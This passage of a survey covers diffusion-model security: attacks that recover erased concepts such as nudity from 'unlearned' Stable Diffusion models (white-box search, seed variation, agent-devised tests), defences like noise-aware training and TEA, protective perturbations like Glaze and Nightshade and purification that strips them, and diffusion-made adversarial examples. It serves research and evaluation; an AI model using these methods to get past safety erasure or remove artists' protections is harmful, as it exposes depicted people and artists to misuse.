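UnlearnDiffAtk, the usual white-box tool, uses the erased model's own weights to guide the search, which can reveal failures that ordinary prompts miss. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using several methods. After erasure with GLoCE, a face classifier recognised the celebrities in only 5.2% of pictures made from ordinary prompts, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38% of the time. Its success rate was 92% against ESD, 76% against UCE and 4% against TEA. The attack used 50 pictures per method, so TEA's 4% is two pictures, and the 6% for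 each of the next two methods is three.

The classifier also counted a picture with no face as a successful removal. With ESD, only 66% to 74% of the pictures generated for erased celebrities contained a face, so part of ESD's score on ordinary prompts came from pictures without one.

### The random seed

If the right starting noise is enough to bring a removed concept back, none of these tests needs an unusual prompt. Software usually generates this noise from a number called the seed. Komaei Koma and colleagues generated pictures from each of 200 prompts that ask for nudity, first with the benchmark's fixed seed and then with 20 others.

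They argue that testing with one seed creates an illusion of safety, but ESD's overall failure rate was similar with one fixed seed and with 20 seeds. It failed on 28 of 200 pictures (14%) with the fixed seed and on 510 of 4,000 (12.75%) with 20.

Testing with a single seed gave misleading results for individual prompts. Among prompts that passed with the fixed seed, other seeds produced nudity in 7% of pictures with ESD, 4% with a method called ACE and 25% with UCE. If every passing prompt carried ESD's 7% risk, ten pictures from one prompt would include at least one failure 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because the risk differs between prompts. Komaei Koma and colleagues' highest rate, 55%, comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had hardly erased anything, failing on 152 of the 200 fixed-seed pictures compared with 169 for the original model.

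#### Training on the seeds that fail

Erasure methods normally train on random starting noise. Once training has removed the concept from most draws, most further updates are of little use, and developers cannot train for long without damaging other abilities. Komaei Koma and colleagues therefore choose the noise. At each update, their procedure generates pictures from 20 draws, and a nudity detector gives each a score A between 0 and 1. The erasure loss for draw i then gets the weight

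w_i = A_i / (Ā + γ)

where Ā is the average score of the 20 pictures and γ = 0.0001 prevents division by zero. If one picture scores 0.9 and the other 19 score 0.05, the average is 0.0925. The first draw gets a weight of about 9.7 and the others about 0.5. The procedure uses only the four draws with the largest weights.

The team applied this noise-aware training to four erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each table cell gives the failure rate with standard training, then with noise-aware training. Ordinary prompts are the 200 prompts, each run with 20 seeds.

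| Method | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell (black-box) | UnlearnDiffAtk (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8% / 5.0% | 45.68% / 35.55% | 76.35% / 23.28% |
| ACE | 12.3% / 1.5% | 0.20% / 0.00% | 2.81% / 2.42% |
| EAP | 28.6% / 16.0% | 53.13% / 32.38% | 21.74% / 15.58% |
| RECELER | 17.3% / 8.2% | 1.38% / 0.43% | 19.14% / 11.88% |

Every rate fell. ESD's white-box rate fell most, although nearly a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. ACE's fell by 0.39 percentage points, but the attack results have no error margins, so this difference may be due to chance.

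The effect on image quality was mixed. FID improved slightly for ESD, from 18.49 to 18.32, but worsened from 18.45 to 18.97 for ACE and from 16.70 to 17.75 for EAP. Erasing with ESD took about seven and a half hours instead of four and a half, because the procedure has to generate 20 pictures for each update.

The team used a different detector, Open-NSFW2, for the main results to check that the model had not just learned to fool the one used in training. They also measured failures with the training detector and with five human judges, who saw images from half of the prompts. The failure rate for standard ESD was 5.3% according to the training detector, 12.8% according to Open-NSFW2 and 24% according to the human judges. Noise-aware training lowered these rates to 2.3%, 5.0% and 2.8%. The improvement is therefore well supported, but the measured failure rate depends heavily on who or what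 judges the images.

### Hardening the text encoder

AdvUnlearn applies adversarial training to concept erasure. Each round searches for prompts that bring the concept back, then updates the text encoder to suppress the concept even when those prompts are used. Farashah and colleagues give its training time as about 15 hours.

TEA takes about five seconds and needs no attack prompts. It trains on 250 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that contains the concept and a harmless one about a similar scene. TEA trains a small second network to identify from the encoded words which prompt contained the concept, and trains the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. Another loss keeps the encoding of harmless prompts close to the original. TEA does not change the denoiser.

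Farashah and colleagues justify this with a bound. Let R_c be the probability that the edited model draws the concept when a prompt asks for it, and R_a the probability when a harmless prompt doesn't. Then

R_c ≤ R_a + ½ · d

Here ½ · d is the largest gap, for any classifier in a chosen family, between the share of concept prompts it flags and the share of harmless prompts it flags. If R_a is 1% and the best classifier flags 60% of the concept prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, the model draws the concept for at most 11% of concept prompts.

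The bound is an average over prompts like those used to define the concept, whereas an attacker looks for exceptions. It also requires a family of classifiers that includes some matched to the denoiser's own behaviour. Farashah and colleagues estimated the separation with simple linear classifiers, which could miss a difference that the denoiser responds to. The bound explains why the method might work but does not guarantee that it will resist attacks.

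The next table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The success rate is an average over three published sets of attack prompts: MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D.

| Method | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% | – | 31.45 |
| UCE | 43.4% | 11.75 | 31.28 |
| ESD | 32.6% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| SalUn | 4.0% | 36.44 | 28.80 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
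| TEA | 1.1% | 13.96 | 30.72 |

UCE and ESD changed ordinary pictures least but left many attacks working. SalUn stopped most attacks but damaged ordinary pictures most. TEA trains faster than AdvUnlearn and its pictures match their prompts better, but the two methods' attack success rates are nearly the same. The FID values seem to measure distance from the original model's pictures, which would explain why that model has no FID value. They therefore aren't comparable with those of Komaei Koma and colleagues.

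#### Newer models

Concept erasure has worked less well on newer architectures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced the average success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%, while two rival methods reduced it to about 25%. TEA's FID was worse, at 11.03 against 8.87 for the better rival.

Farashah and colleagues then took the encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and put them into FLUX.1-dev, which uses encoders of the same design, with no further training. The average success rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. For Ring-A-Bell alone, it was still 48.1%. When they looked at pictures that counted as successes, they found clothed people whose shoulders or midriffs had set off the nudity detector. They judged the same pictures again with LlavaGuard, a model that rates the safety of an image:

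| Attack prompts on FLUX.1-dev | Nudity detector, original / TEA | LlavaGuard, original / TEA |
|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% / 12.2% | 11.5% / 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% / 48.1% | 46.8% / 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% / 13.2% | 20.7% / 0.8% |

LlavaGuard also gave lower rates for the original model, so by its measure both the threat and the failure of concept removal were smaller than they had appeared. About one in six Ring-A-Bell prompts still worked.

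Komaei Koma and colleagues used a different erasure method on the same model and measured failures on their 200 ordinary prompts. The failure rate fell from 38.9% to 25.1% with standard training and to 17.6% with noise-aware training.

TEA's encoders are easy to move between models, which also limits the method's use. Someone who downloads an erased model could put the original encoder back, and the unchanged denoiser would respond to it as before. Erasure in the encoder is therefore much better protection for a service that keeps its model private than for a model that people can download.

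### Tests by language-model agents

A fixed list of attack prompts goes out of date once developers know it. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STACE, a system in which language-model agents devise the tests. One agent proposes a test idea based on summaries of published research, another criticises it as unoriginal, impractical or vague, and a third writes and runs the code. A separate image model or a nudity detector then judges whether the erased concept appears in the pictures. The agents repeat this for ten rounds, with ten pictures per idea, and use the results of each round in the next.

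Xue and colleagues ran STACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after a light round of concept erasure with ESD, for ten concepts including birds, Van Gogh's style, Superman and violence. The erased concept appeared in 51.1% of STACE's images. They reported 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell, the best of the five other testing methods they compared, but the ten figures they list for it average 48.9%, so STACE's lead is about two percentage points.

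Results varied widely by concept. STACE did much better on Van Gogh (90% against 56%) and Mickey Mouse (20% against 1%), but worse on dogs (60% against 90%) and violence (20% against 54%). No single tester found the most failures for every concept, so a developer who relied on only one would have thought some concepts safer than they were.

The agents also tested other erasure methods, counting an idea as successful if at least one of its ten pictures showed the concept. On average, 68% of ideas succeeded against the light version of ESD, 57% against UCE, 50% against SalUn and 34% against MACE, which adds small adapters to the attention layers. With more ESD training, the rate against ESD fell to 39%. These figures are not comparable with the 51.1%, because an idea that works on only 7% of pictures has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten pictures.

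### Gone, or only not found?

A low attack success rate puts an upper limit on the danger only if the attacker searched well, and the results for ordinary prompts suggest that some of these searches were poor. Under standard training, ACE produced nudity in 12.3% of pictures from ordinary prompts, but in only 2.81% of white-box attacks and 0.20% of black-box ones. The prompt sets differ, and so may the detectors. However, even the more lenient detector, used in noise-aware training, found nudity in 5.7% of the ordinary pictures, a higher rate than either attack achieved.

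The results for EAP have the same problem. The white-box attack succeeded against it 21.74% of the time and the black-box attack 53.13%. A thorough white-box search should succeed at least as often as a black-box one on the same requests, because a white-box tester can try everything a black-box tester can.

ACE with noise-aware training produced no failures in 4,000 pictures from Ring-A-Bell prompts. If the pictures were independent, the true failure rate for such prompts would be below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, and the white-box attack on the same model succeeded 2.42% of the time. Komaei Koma and colleagues say they have reduced the problem but have not certified that the concept is gone.

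All of these attacks also leave the weights unchanged, whereas a relearning attack fine-tunes the erased model on a few pictures of the concept to recover it. Farashah and colleagues did not test this and call it an open problem. Testing it would help show whether erasure removes knowledge or only hides it. A developer could compare how many pictures it takes to restore a concept with how many it takes to teach it to a similar model that never learned it. If the erased model needs far fewer, it had kept much of the concept.

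## Perturbations that protect images from being learned or edited

Artists and photographers can add a protective perturbation to a picture before publishing it, which makes the picture an adversarial example against other people's generators. The opponent is a person who may want to use a generator to copy a painter's style, make fake photographs of someone's face or alter a picture with an editing tool.

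*Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two parts of a latent diffusion model that image owners can target, the denoiser and the image encoder.

### Raising the training loss

AdvDM, from 2023, is the earliest method that Peng and colleagues found. It protects mainly against Textual Inversion, which only learns a new token. The owner of a picture x looks for the change δ that maximises the generator's own training loss:

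maximise E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖², with every pixel of δ within ±η

Here z_t is the noisy latent of the perturbed image x + δ, y is the prompt and η is the perturbation budget. The search for δ works like PGD, but it uses the generator's loss instead of a classifier's and averages it over random timesteps and noise. Someone who then tries to teach the model the subject has to fit a token to images that the model denoises badly.

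DreamBooth is harder to disrupt because it changes the model's weights. A perturbation that raises the loss of the original model may stop working once training has adapted the weights to it. The owner's real problem is therefore

maximise over δ [ minimise over θ L(x + δ; θ) ]

so the loss should stay high even after the opponent has trained on the picture. The two halves depend on each other. The owner needs the opponent's trained model to find the best perturbation, but the opponent's model depends on the perturbation.

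Anti-DreamBooth approximates a solution by imitating the opponent. It keeps a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and repeats three steps:

1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy on clean pictures of the person.
2. Adjust the perturbations to raise the copy's loss.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate on the perturbed pictures.

The perturbations therefore face a model that is already learning from them.

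### Moving the encoding

Glaze protects an artist's style by changing how the encoder represents a picture. It first uses an existing model to redraw the picture in an unrelated style, giving a target x_style. It then looks for a change that brings the two encodings together:

minimise ‖Enc(x + δ) − Enc(x_style)‖, with LPIPS(x + δ, x) below a limit

The LPIPS constraint limits how different the picture may look to a person, which is looser than a fixed budget for each pixel. The painting keeps its style to a viewer, but a model that trains on it receives latents closer to those of another style.

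Mist both raises the denoising loss and pulls the encoding towards a chosen target image, with a weight to balance the two. The recommended target has high contrast and sharp edges. PhotoGuard, which protects pictures from editing, can also move the encoding towards a target such as random noise.

Most of the damage seems to come through the encoder. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) bypassed the encoder by perturbing latents directly, then trained DreamBooth on them. The model reproduced the altered latents faithfully and did not break down. Peng and colleagues report that the developers of SDS, another protection, found something similar even with a larger budget. A protection that relies on one encoder is vulnerable to anything that replaces that encoder or changes how the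 picture reaches it.

### Corrupting a concept

In Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the artist Karla Ortiz tells the computer scientist Ben Zhao that she would love a tool that made image generators produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt. Nightshade, from Zhao's lab, comes close to this.

Nightshade generates pictures of an unrelated concept and perturbs the owner's picture until its encoding is close to that of one of them. A picture of a dog might then have the encoding of a cat, although it still looks like a dog and has a correct caption. If enough such pictures enter a training set, the model learns to associate the word "dog" with cats. Clean-label backdoor poisoning also leaves captions correct, but Nightshade needs no hidden trigger because the damage appears with ordinary prompts.

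Glaze is meant to make an artist's pictures less useful to someone copying that artist, while Nightshade is meant to harm any model trained on the pictures. One poisoned picture of a dog can do little to a model trained on thousands of dog pictures, so Nightshade depends on many image owners using it.

### Who moves first

Someone who adds a protective perturbation to an image has to publish it before knowing what anyone will do with it. An attacker trying to fool a classifier, by contrast, can usually tune the image to a finished model.

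Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, write the opponent's process as

edited picture = Editor( P(x + δ), y )

where y is the editing instruction and P is any processing beforehand. The owner chooses δ once, usually by testing it on a single surrogate model. The opponent then chooses both P and the editor. A dependable protection would need a δ that works for the worst combination of the two, whereas most published methods optimise it for one editor and no processing.

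The owner can't fix a failed perturbation on copies that other people have already saved. Someone can keep a copy until a better tool appears, so a perturbation made in 2023 has to work against editors released in 2026. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, also point out that the owner has only one chance to protect an image.

A diffusion model that is insensitive to a protective perturbation may redraw the picture without it, giving the opponent a clean copy to use with any model, including the one the owner targeted. This problem doesn't arise when an adversarial example fails to transfer to another classifier, because the altered pixels remain in the image.

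### What purification does to the protections

The opponent can purify a protected picture with a filter or a generative model, much as a defender can clean a classifier's inputs. Zhao and colleagues tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks covering portraits, objects and animals. They tuned every perturbation to the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16/255. Their purifier, EditorClean, is based on a FLUX model and was trained without access to the protection methods or to protected pictures.

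Each picture was edited with and without protection, using the same random seed, and the two results were compared. PSNR measures, in decibels, how close two pictures are pixel by pixel, and a gain of 3 dB means about half the squared error. A protection works if the PSNR is low and the FID is high. The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Protection | PSNR, protected | PSNR, purified | FID, protected | FID, purified |
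|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 18.5 | 60.4 | 24.5 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 19.4 | 78.8 | 21.1 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 19.3 | 53.5 | 19.9 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 17.9 | 71.8 | 29.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 17.5 | 69.9 | 33.9 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 19.1 | 42.6 | 22.2 |
| None | – | 19.6 | – | 19.3 |

The last row shows that EditorClean lowers the PSNR of even an unprotected picture to 19.6, so a protected picture can't be expected to score much higher. Pictures protected with AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard came within 0.3 of that figure, which means almost none of their protection was left. Mist and PhotoGuard still gave a little protection.

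These perturbations were also fairly visible, and Zhao and colleagues say they are at the upper limit of what people would realistically use. With a budget of 8/255, the protections were weaker from the start. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, then worked better against DiffusionGuard than EditorClean did (PSNR of 20.3 versus 19.4).

The team also tested whether a model could learn an artist's style through Textual Inversion. They used works by three artists, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 generated pictures per artist. The table gives the share of generated pictures that a CLIP classifier assigned to the right style.

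| Protection | No processing | JPEG compression | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 9.0% | 66.0% | 99.7% |
| Mist | 0.7% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
| PhotoGuard | 12.3% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| SDS | 16.7% | 64.7% | 99.7% |
| None | 99.7% | 100% | 98.7% |

The protections worked very well against an opponent who did nothing to the pictures, and hardly at all against one who purified them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, found the same pattern for faces. They tested Anti-DreamBooth and three related methods, SimAC, DisDiff and HF-ADB, under conditions that favoured the owner, who knew the opponent's model and training prompt. They trained DreamBooth on the protected photographs and counted the generated portraits in which a detector found no face.

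Without protection, the detector found no face in 13% of portraits. This rate rose to 90% with Anti-DreamBooth, 100% with SimAC and 87% with DisDiff, but stayed at 13% with HF-ADB. DiffPure, a diffusion-based purification method, reduced the three higher rates to between 23% and 30%, while conventional image filters, which involve no machine learning, reduced them to between 13% and 30%.

These figures come from one person's photographs, with 30 pictures per prompt. The remaining gap between 30% and 13% is therefore nine pictures compared with four and could be chance. Chen and colleagues say that other people's photographs showed the same trend, and they report a second case in which SimAC's rate fell from 97% to zero. How well the protections worked also depended on the prompt. Even before purification, when the prompt asked for a plain photo instead of a portrait, the detector found no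 face in only 27% of pictures with Anti-DreamBooth and 3% with SimAC.

### Changing the model

Zhao and colleagues conclude that protections transfer poorly between models, but their evidence for this is less clear than their evidence on purification. When they edited the protected pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of 1.5, PSNR fell slightly for four of the six protections, so by that measure those four worked slightly better on the newer version. FID improved for all six, but only by 2 to 11 points.

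Larger differences between models seem to matter more. Zhao and colleagues gave protected pictures to five other systems, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Qwen-Image, and all five edited them successfully. The paper gives examples but no scores, so the protection's failure rate is unknown.

Protection can work on a newer architecture if the owner targets it. When tuned to Step1X-Edit, a diffusion transformer, AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard all badly distorted its edits. Purification with EditorClean then raised the PSNR from 17.7–20.1 to about 22.8. EditorClean is also a diffusion transformer, so a different model of the same general kind was enough to weaken the perturbation.

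Pleimling and colleagues removed protective perturbations using general image-to-image models, such as FLUX and GPT-4o, with a short plain-language instruction, showing that an attacker doesn't need a special purifier. Their eight case studies covered six protection schemes, including some watermarks. They report that this approach beat the specialised attacks they compared it with, and that larger, more advanced models removed perturbations better. If that trend continues, images published today will become less protected as general models improve.

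### Detecting protected pictures

Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, according to the LightShed project page. Because both tools are public, anyone can use them to make pairs of clean and protected images and study the difference. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such examples to recognise and remove the perturbations.

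*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how to detect protective perturbations. A network approximately reconstructs the perturbation without the image content. The detector then calculates the reconstruction's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are, and compares that entropy with a threshold. This works because perturbations from image protection tools have a more regular structure than natural images.

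LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that one model can recognise several kinds of protection, including those made with different techniques.

When a developer detects a protective perturbation, the effect on the artist depends on what the developer does next. If the developer discards every flagged picture, the perturbation has worked as an opt-out, which is what many artists want. If the developer removes the perturbation and trains on the picture anyway, the protection has failed. Either response also keeps Nightshade's poison from reaching the model.

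### Attacking the purifier

Yang and colleagues tried to make a perturbation that survives purification. Ideally, the image owner would optimise it through the whole process, including the purifier and the opponent's training. That takes too much memory, since tracking just five denoising steps of a 2 GB purifier needed up to 25 GB. Purification is also random, and its output varied much more between runs than a clean picture differs from a protected one.

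Their method, AntiPure, attacks the purifier instead, so that the purified picture contains defects which the opponent's model then learns. It maximises

L_ddpm + ½ · e^(ᾱ_t − 1) · L_freq + ½ · e^(L_step)

L_ddpm is the purifier's ordinary noise-prediction loss. L_freq rises when the purifier's estimate of the clean image contains more fine detail, measured patch by patch. It targets fine detail because purifiers control it less well than overall structure. L_step rises when the purifier makes the same prediction for a wrong step number as for the right one, which means it can't determine how much noise to remove.

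The test used photographs of 50 people from each of two face datasets, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to about 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The photographs were purified and then used to train DreamBooth. Protection was measured by how closely the generated faces resembled the real person, with lower resemblance meaning better protection.

| Protection, after purification | CelebA-HQ | VGGFace2 |
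|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.656 | 0.592 |
| Mist | 0.669 | 0.594 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.642 | 0.594 |
| SimAC | 0.673 | 0.605 |
| AntiPure | 0.611 | 0.548 |

AntiPure did best on both sets, but the gain is modest. On CelebA-HQ, unprotected and unpurified photographs scored 0.694 for resemblance, and AntiPure lowered this by about 12%. The purifier itself may have caused some of that drop, because the comparison doesn't include unprotected photographs put through the same purifier. Yang and colleagues accept that the faces remain recognisable, and aim instead to leave artefacts that help people spot a fake. They support this with example pictures.

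The ranking of the methods also depends on how thoroughly the opponent purifies the images. After 10 rounds of purification, Anti-DreamBooth protected better, scoring 0.602 against AntiPure's 0.636 (lower is better). After 40 rounds, AntiPure did better, with 0.599 against Anti-DreamBooth's 0.639.

AntiPure assumes that the owner knows the opponent's purifier, so the owner is still at a disadvantage from moving first and now has to guess the purifier as well as the generator. Pleimling and colleagues built their own purifier into two protection methods so that the perturbations could adapt to it, but the purifier still removed them easily. They suggest hiding perturbations in an image's coarse features, but a watermark that already does this failed against a much simpler change to the image.

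### Raised cost or false security

Not all developers of these tools claim that they are unbreakable. PhotoGuard's paper is titled *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, and Peng and colleagues note that its creators showed that its perturbations were weak and called for policies as well. Nightshade's developers say they aim to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that licensing them becomes a realistic alternative. On this view, a protection that stops some opponents and slows others is worth having.

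TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection", and Chen et al. and Pleimling et al. make similar criticisms. In a University of Cambridge article, Foerster says that artists need to know they are still at risk.

The measured purification times show where the developers' argument is weak. EditorClean takes about a minute per picture on one graphics card, so someone copying a painter from 20 pictures would need about 20 minutes. At that speed, a company would need about 1,900 years on one card to purify a billion pictures, which is a real expense. But a detector like LightShed would let the company purify only the protected pictures. If those were 1% of the total, the work would take 19 years on one card, or about a week on 1,000 cards.

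Partial protection is most plausible against people who don't process the pictures first. The Textual Inversion results show that perturbations strongly disrupt learning from unprocessed pictures, provided that people use the model the owner expected. However, casual users are also likely to choose a commercial editor, and the examples from Zhao and colleagues suggest that protections tuned to Stable Diffusion have little effect on those editors. None of these studies measured how often real users purify pictures or which tools they choose, so nobody yet knows how much misuse the perturbations prevent.

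For an artist who would publish the work anyway, a weak protection does little harm beyond adding some visible noise. The criticism that these tools give a false sense of security matters more for people who post pictures only because they trust the tool, such as someone who would otherwise keep photographs of their face private. Zhao and colleagues recommend treating perturbations as one layer of protection, alongside records of where a picture came from and enforcement by the platforms that host it.

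## Adversarial images made with diffusion models

Attackers can also use a diffusion model against another model, usually an image classifier. One way is to steer the denoising so that the target model errs on the finished image, while people still recognise what it shows.

### Steering the sampler

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, start with a diffusion model that draws a requested class, such as a mushroom. At each denoising step, the model produces the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} as usual. The attack then adds a correction:

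x\*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + s · σ_t² · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_{t−1})

Here y_a is the wrong label the attacker wants, and p_f(y_a | x) is the probability that the victim classifier f gives this label for image x. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely, σ_t is the size of the fresh noise at that step, and s is the guidance strength. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim uses the gradient of a stand-in model. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also adds a gradient at each step, then blends the result with a noised reference image.

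The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. The normal step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ_t². The attacker wants images that are probable under this Gaussian and likely to get the label y_a, so they multiply it by p_f(y_a | x). Near m, the logarithm of p_f is roughly linear with gradient g, so p_f is roughly proportional to e^{g·(x−m)}. Multiplying the Gaussian by this factor gives another Gaussian with the same variance and mean m + σ_t² · g. This is the equation with s = 1, and a higher s gives the classifier more weight.

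Raising the guidance strength s makes the classifier err more often, but the image looks less natural because it moves away from those the generator learned to make. AdvDiff used s = 0.7 in its main ImageNet tests, and its images had noisy textures at s = 10.

### Outside the perturbation budget

A pixel attack such as PGD stays within a small perturbation budget, so researchers can assume that the altered picture keeps its original label. Unrestricted adversarial examples have no such limit, so an attacker might recolour a wall, redraw the background or generate a whole new picture.

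A defence proved only for small pixel changes doesn't cover these images. Suppose a proof shows that no change of up to 4/255 per pixel alters a classifier's answer on a photograph. A redrawn version may change pixels by far more than that, and a picture generated from scratch has no original to measure from. Applying the same proof method to the new picture could even certify a wrong answer, because the method shows only that the answer is stable.

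Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pixel attacks, on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier. AutoAttack succeeded 56.2% of the time with a budget of 8/255, while AdvDiff succeeded 92.4% of the time. Against randomised smoothing, a defence with provable guarantees for small changes, AutoAttack succeeded 38.9% of the time. A version of AdvDiff that pushes the image away from the right label, instead of towards a chosen wrong one, succeeded 82.8% of the time.

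Without a budget, researchers need another way to decide whether the classifier is really wrong. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose a definition for altered photographs that the classifier originally got right. The altered photograph must meet three conditions:

- People most often give it the same label as the original.
- The classifier gives it a different label.
- People rate it, on average, about as real as unaltered photographs.

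The first condition is essential, because if the picture of a mushroom now shows a snail, a classifier that labels it "snail" is correct. The third condition matters less if an automated system acts on the picture without anyone looking at it first.

### Transfer between classifiers

Some ordinary photographs fool many classifiers. A classifier that associates sharks with the sea may misclassify a shark lying on sand, and other classifiers may have learned the same shortcut. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) try to cause such mistakes by generating images that contain features of both the right and the wrong class.

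They combine the classifier's gradient with a change to the prompt's influence. Let v_y be the change that a prompt naming the right class makes to the noise prediction, and v_both the change made by a prompt naming both classes. The sampler uses

(1 − μ) · ω · v_y + μ · ρ · v_both

where ω and ρ are fixed weights and μ, between 0 and 1, sets the mix. They also average the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens the effect of faint pixel patterns.

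Each run generated 2,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using gradients from one classifier, and tested them on that classifier and eight others. The largest classifier was ViT-H, one of the eight others. The wrong label was either random or the class whose name was closest to that of the correct class. The table shows results using gradients from ResNet-50. DiffAttack and ACA alter existing photographs through a diffusion model's latents.

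| Attack | ResNet-50 | Average of eight other models | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary photographs) | 5.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% | 41.8% |
| Classifier guidance as in AdvDiff, random label | 99.6% | 31.4% | 25.8% |
| Classifier guidance as in AdvDiff, similar label | 99.9% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| NatADiff, random label | 96.9% | 51.8% | 36.8% |
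| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3% | 64.3% | 45.3% |

Every diffusion attack transferred, but the pixel attack hardly did. Adversarial training offered little protection, as NatADiff with similar labels succeeded 65.3% and 66.8% of the time on two adversarially trained models.

These transfer rates probably overstate the effect of guidance. The 5.7% error rate is for photographs, but NatADiff's pictures come from a generator prompted with class names. These names can be ambiguous, so a generator prompted with "crane" may draw the machine instead of the bird, which counts as an error even though there was no attack.

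Guidance alone, with random labels, fooled the unseen models 31% to 35% of the time, whichever of three classifiers supplied the gradients, which also suggests a higher baseline. Collins and colleagues found that this kind of guidance changes a picture only slightly, and AutoAttack's small changes barely transferred. When Dai and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet's own classes, similar guidance fooled the classifier Inception-v3 14.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% here. If classifiers would misclassify about a third of the generated pictures anyway, NatADiff's contribution is closer to 20 or 30 percentage points than to the 46 or 59 implied by the table.

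Transfer was also best for the mildest mistakes, where the wrong label was similar to the correct one. Similar labels are often neighbouring categories, such as two dog breeds, that many people would also confuse. In another run, which used random labels and gradients from ViT-H, the average transfer rate reached 70%, but Collins and colleagues say visible defects in those images inflated the rate.

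### Would a person still give the original label?

Automatic scores can improve even as an attack stops working. When Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, NatADiff's average success rate rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, and its FID improved from 67.7 to 61.7. But at high values of μ, some images contained both classes and others contained only the wrong one. The test counts the latter as successes. After inspecting images by hand, they chose μ = 0.2, where they found neither problem.

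If an attack's measured success rate is A, and people no longer give the intended label to a share q of its pictures, the true success rate is at least A − q. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for changed labels in 50 AdvDiff pictures of handwritten digits. People said the label had changed in 102 of 1,000 judgements (about 10%), compared with 425 for an attack based on an older type of generator. If q were also 10% for photographs, a measured transfer rate of 20% could mean a true rate of only 10%. However, the study is a poor guide to photographs because it covered only small images of digits.

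Fazlija and colleagues ran a much larger study of whether people notice the alteration. They tested six attacks with 346 participants. Three of the attacks used diffusion models, and each of these three had 50 participants. Every participant rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacked model was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training.

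| Attack | Success on the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

The team had decided to treat a gap of up to 0.2 as negligible. The actual gaps ranged from 1.1 to 2.4, so none of the attacks came close to passing unnoticed. AdvPP was the hardest to notice but rarely fooled the classifier.

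Participants knew they were looking for alterations and had to pass a practice test on spotting them, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. The adversarially trained victim model may also have forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary classifier would. Participants did not name the objects, so the study doesn't show how many pictures kept their original label.

ACA's images raise the most doubt about whether the original labels still apply. Fazlija and colleagues describe them as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and usually show the main object abstractly. In the NatADiff tests, ACA transferred better than the other attacks on existing photographs. Some of its successes may be images that a person could not label either, although ACA may have changed the images less when aimed at an ordinary classifier.

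Software is not yet a good substitute for human judges. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same rating task, one picture at a time. It rated 96% of real photographs as real and 89% of DiffAttack's pictures as modified, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker has to replace log p_f in the guidance equation with another score, such as one for how well the image matches a false description. Research on this is scarce. Alotaibi and Ahmed catalogued ten papers on diffusion attacks against vision-language models and found only two that guide the sampler or compute gradients through it.

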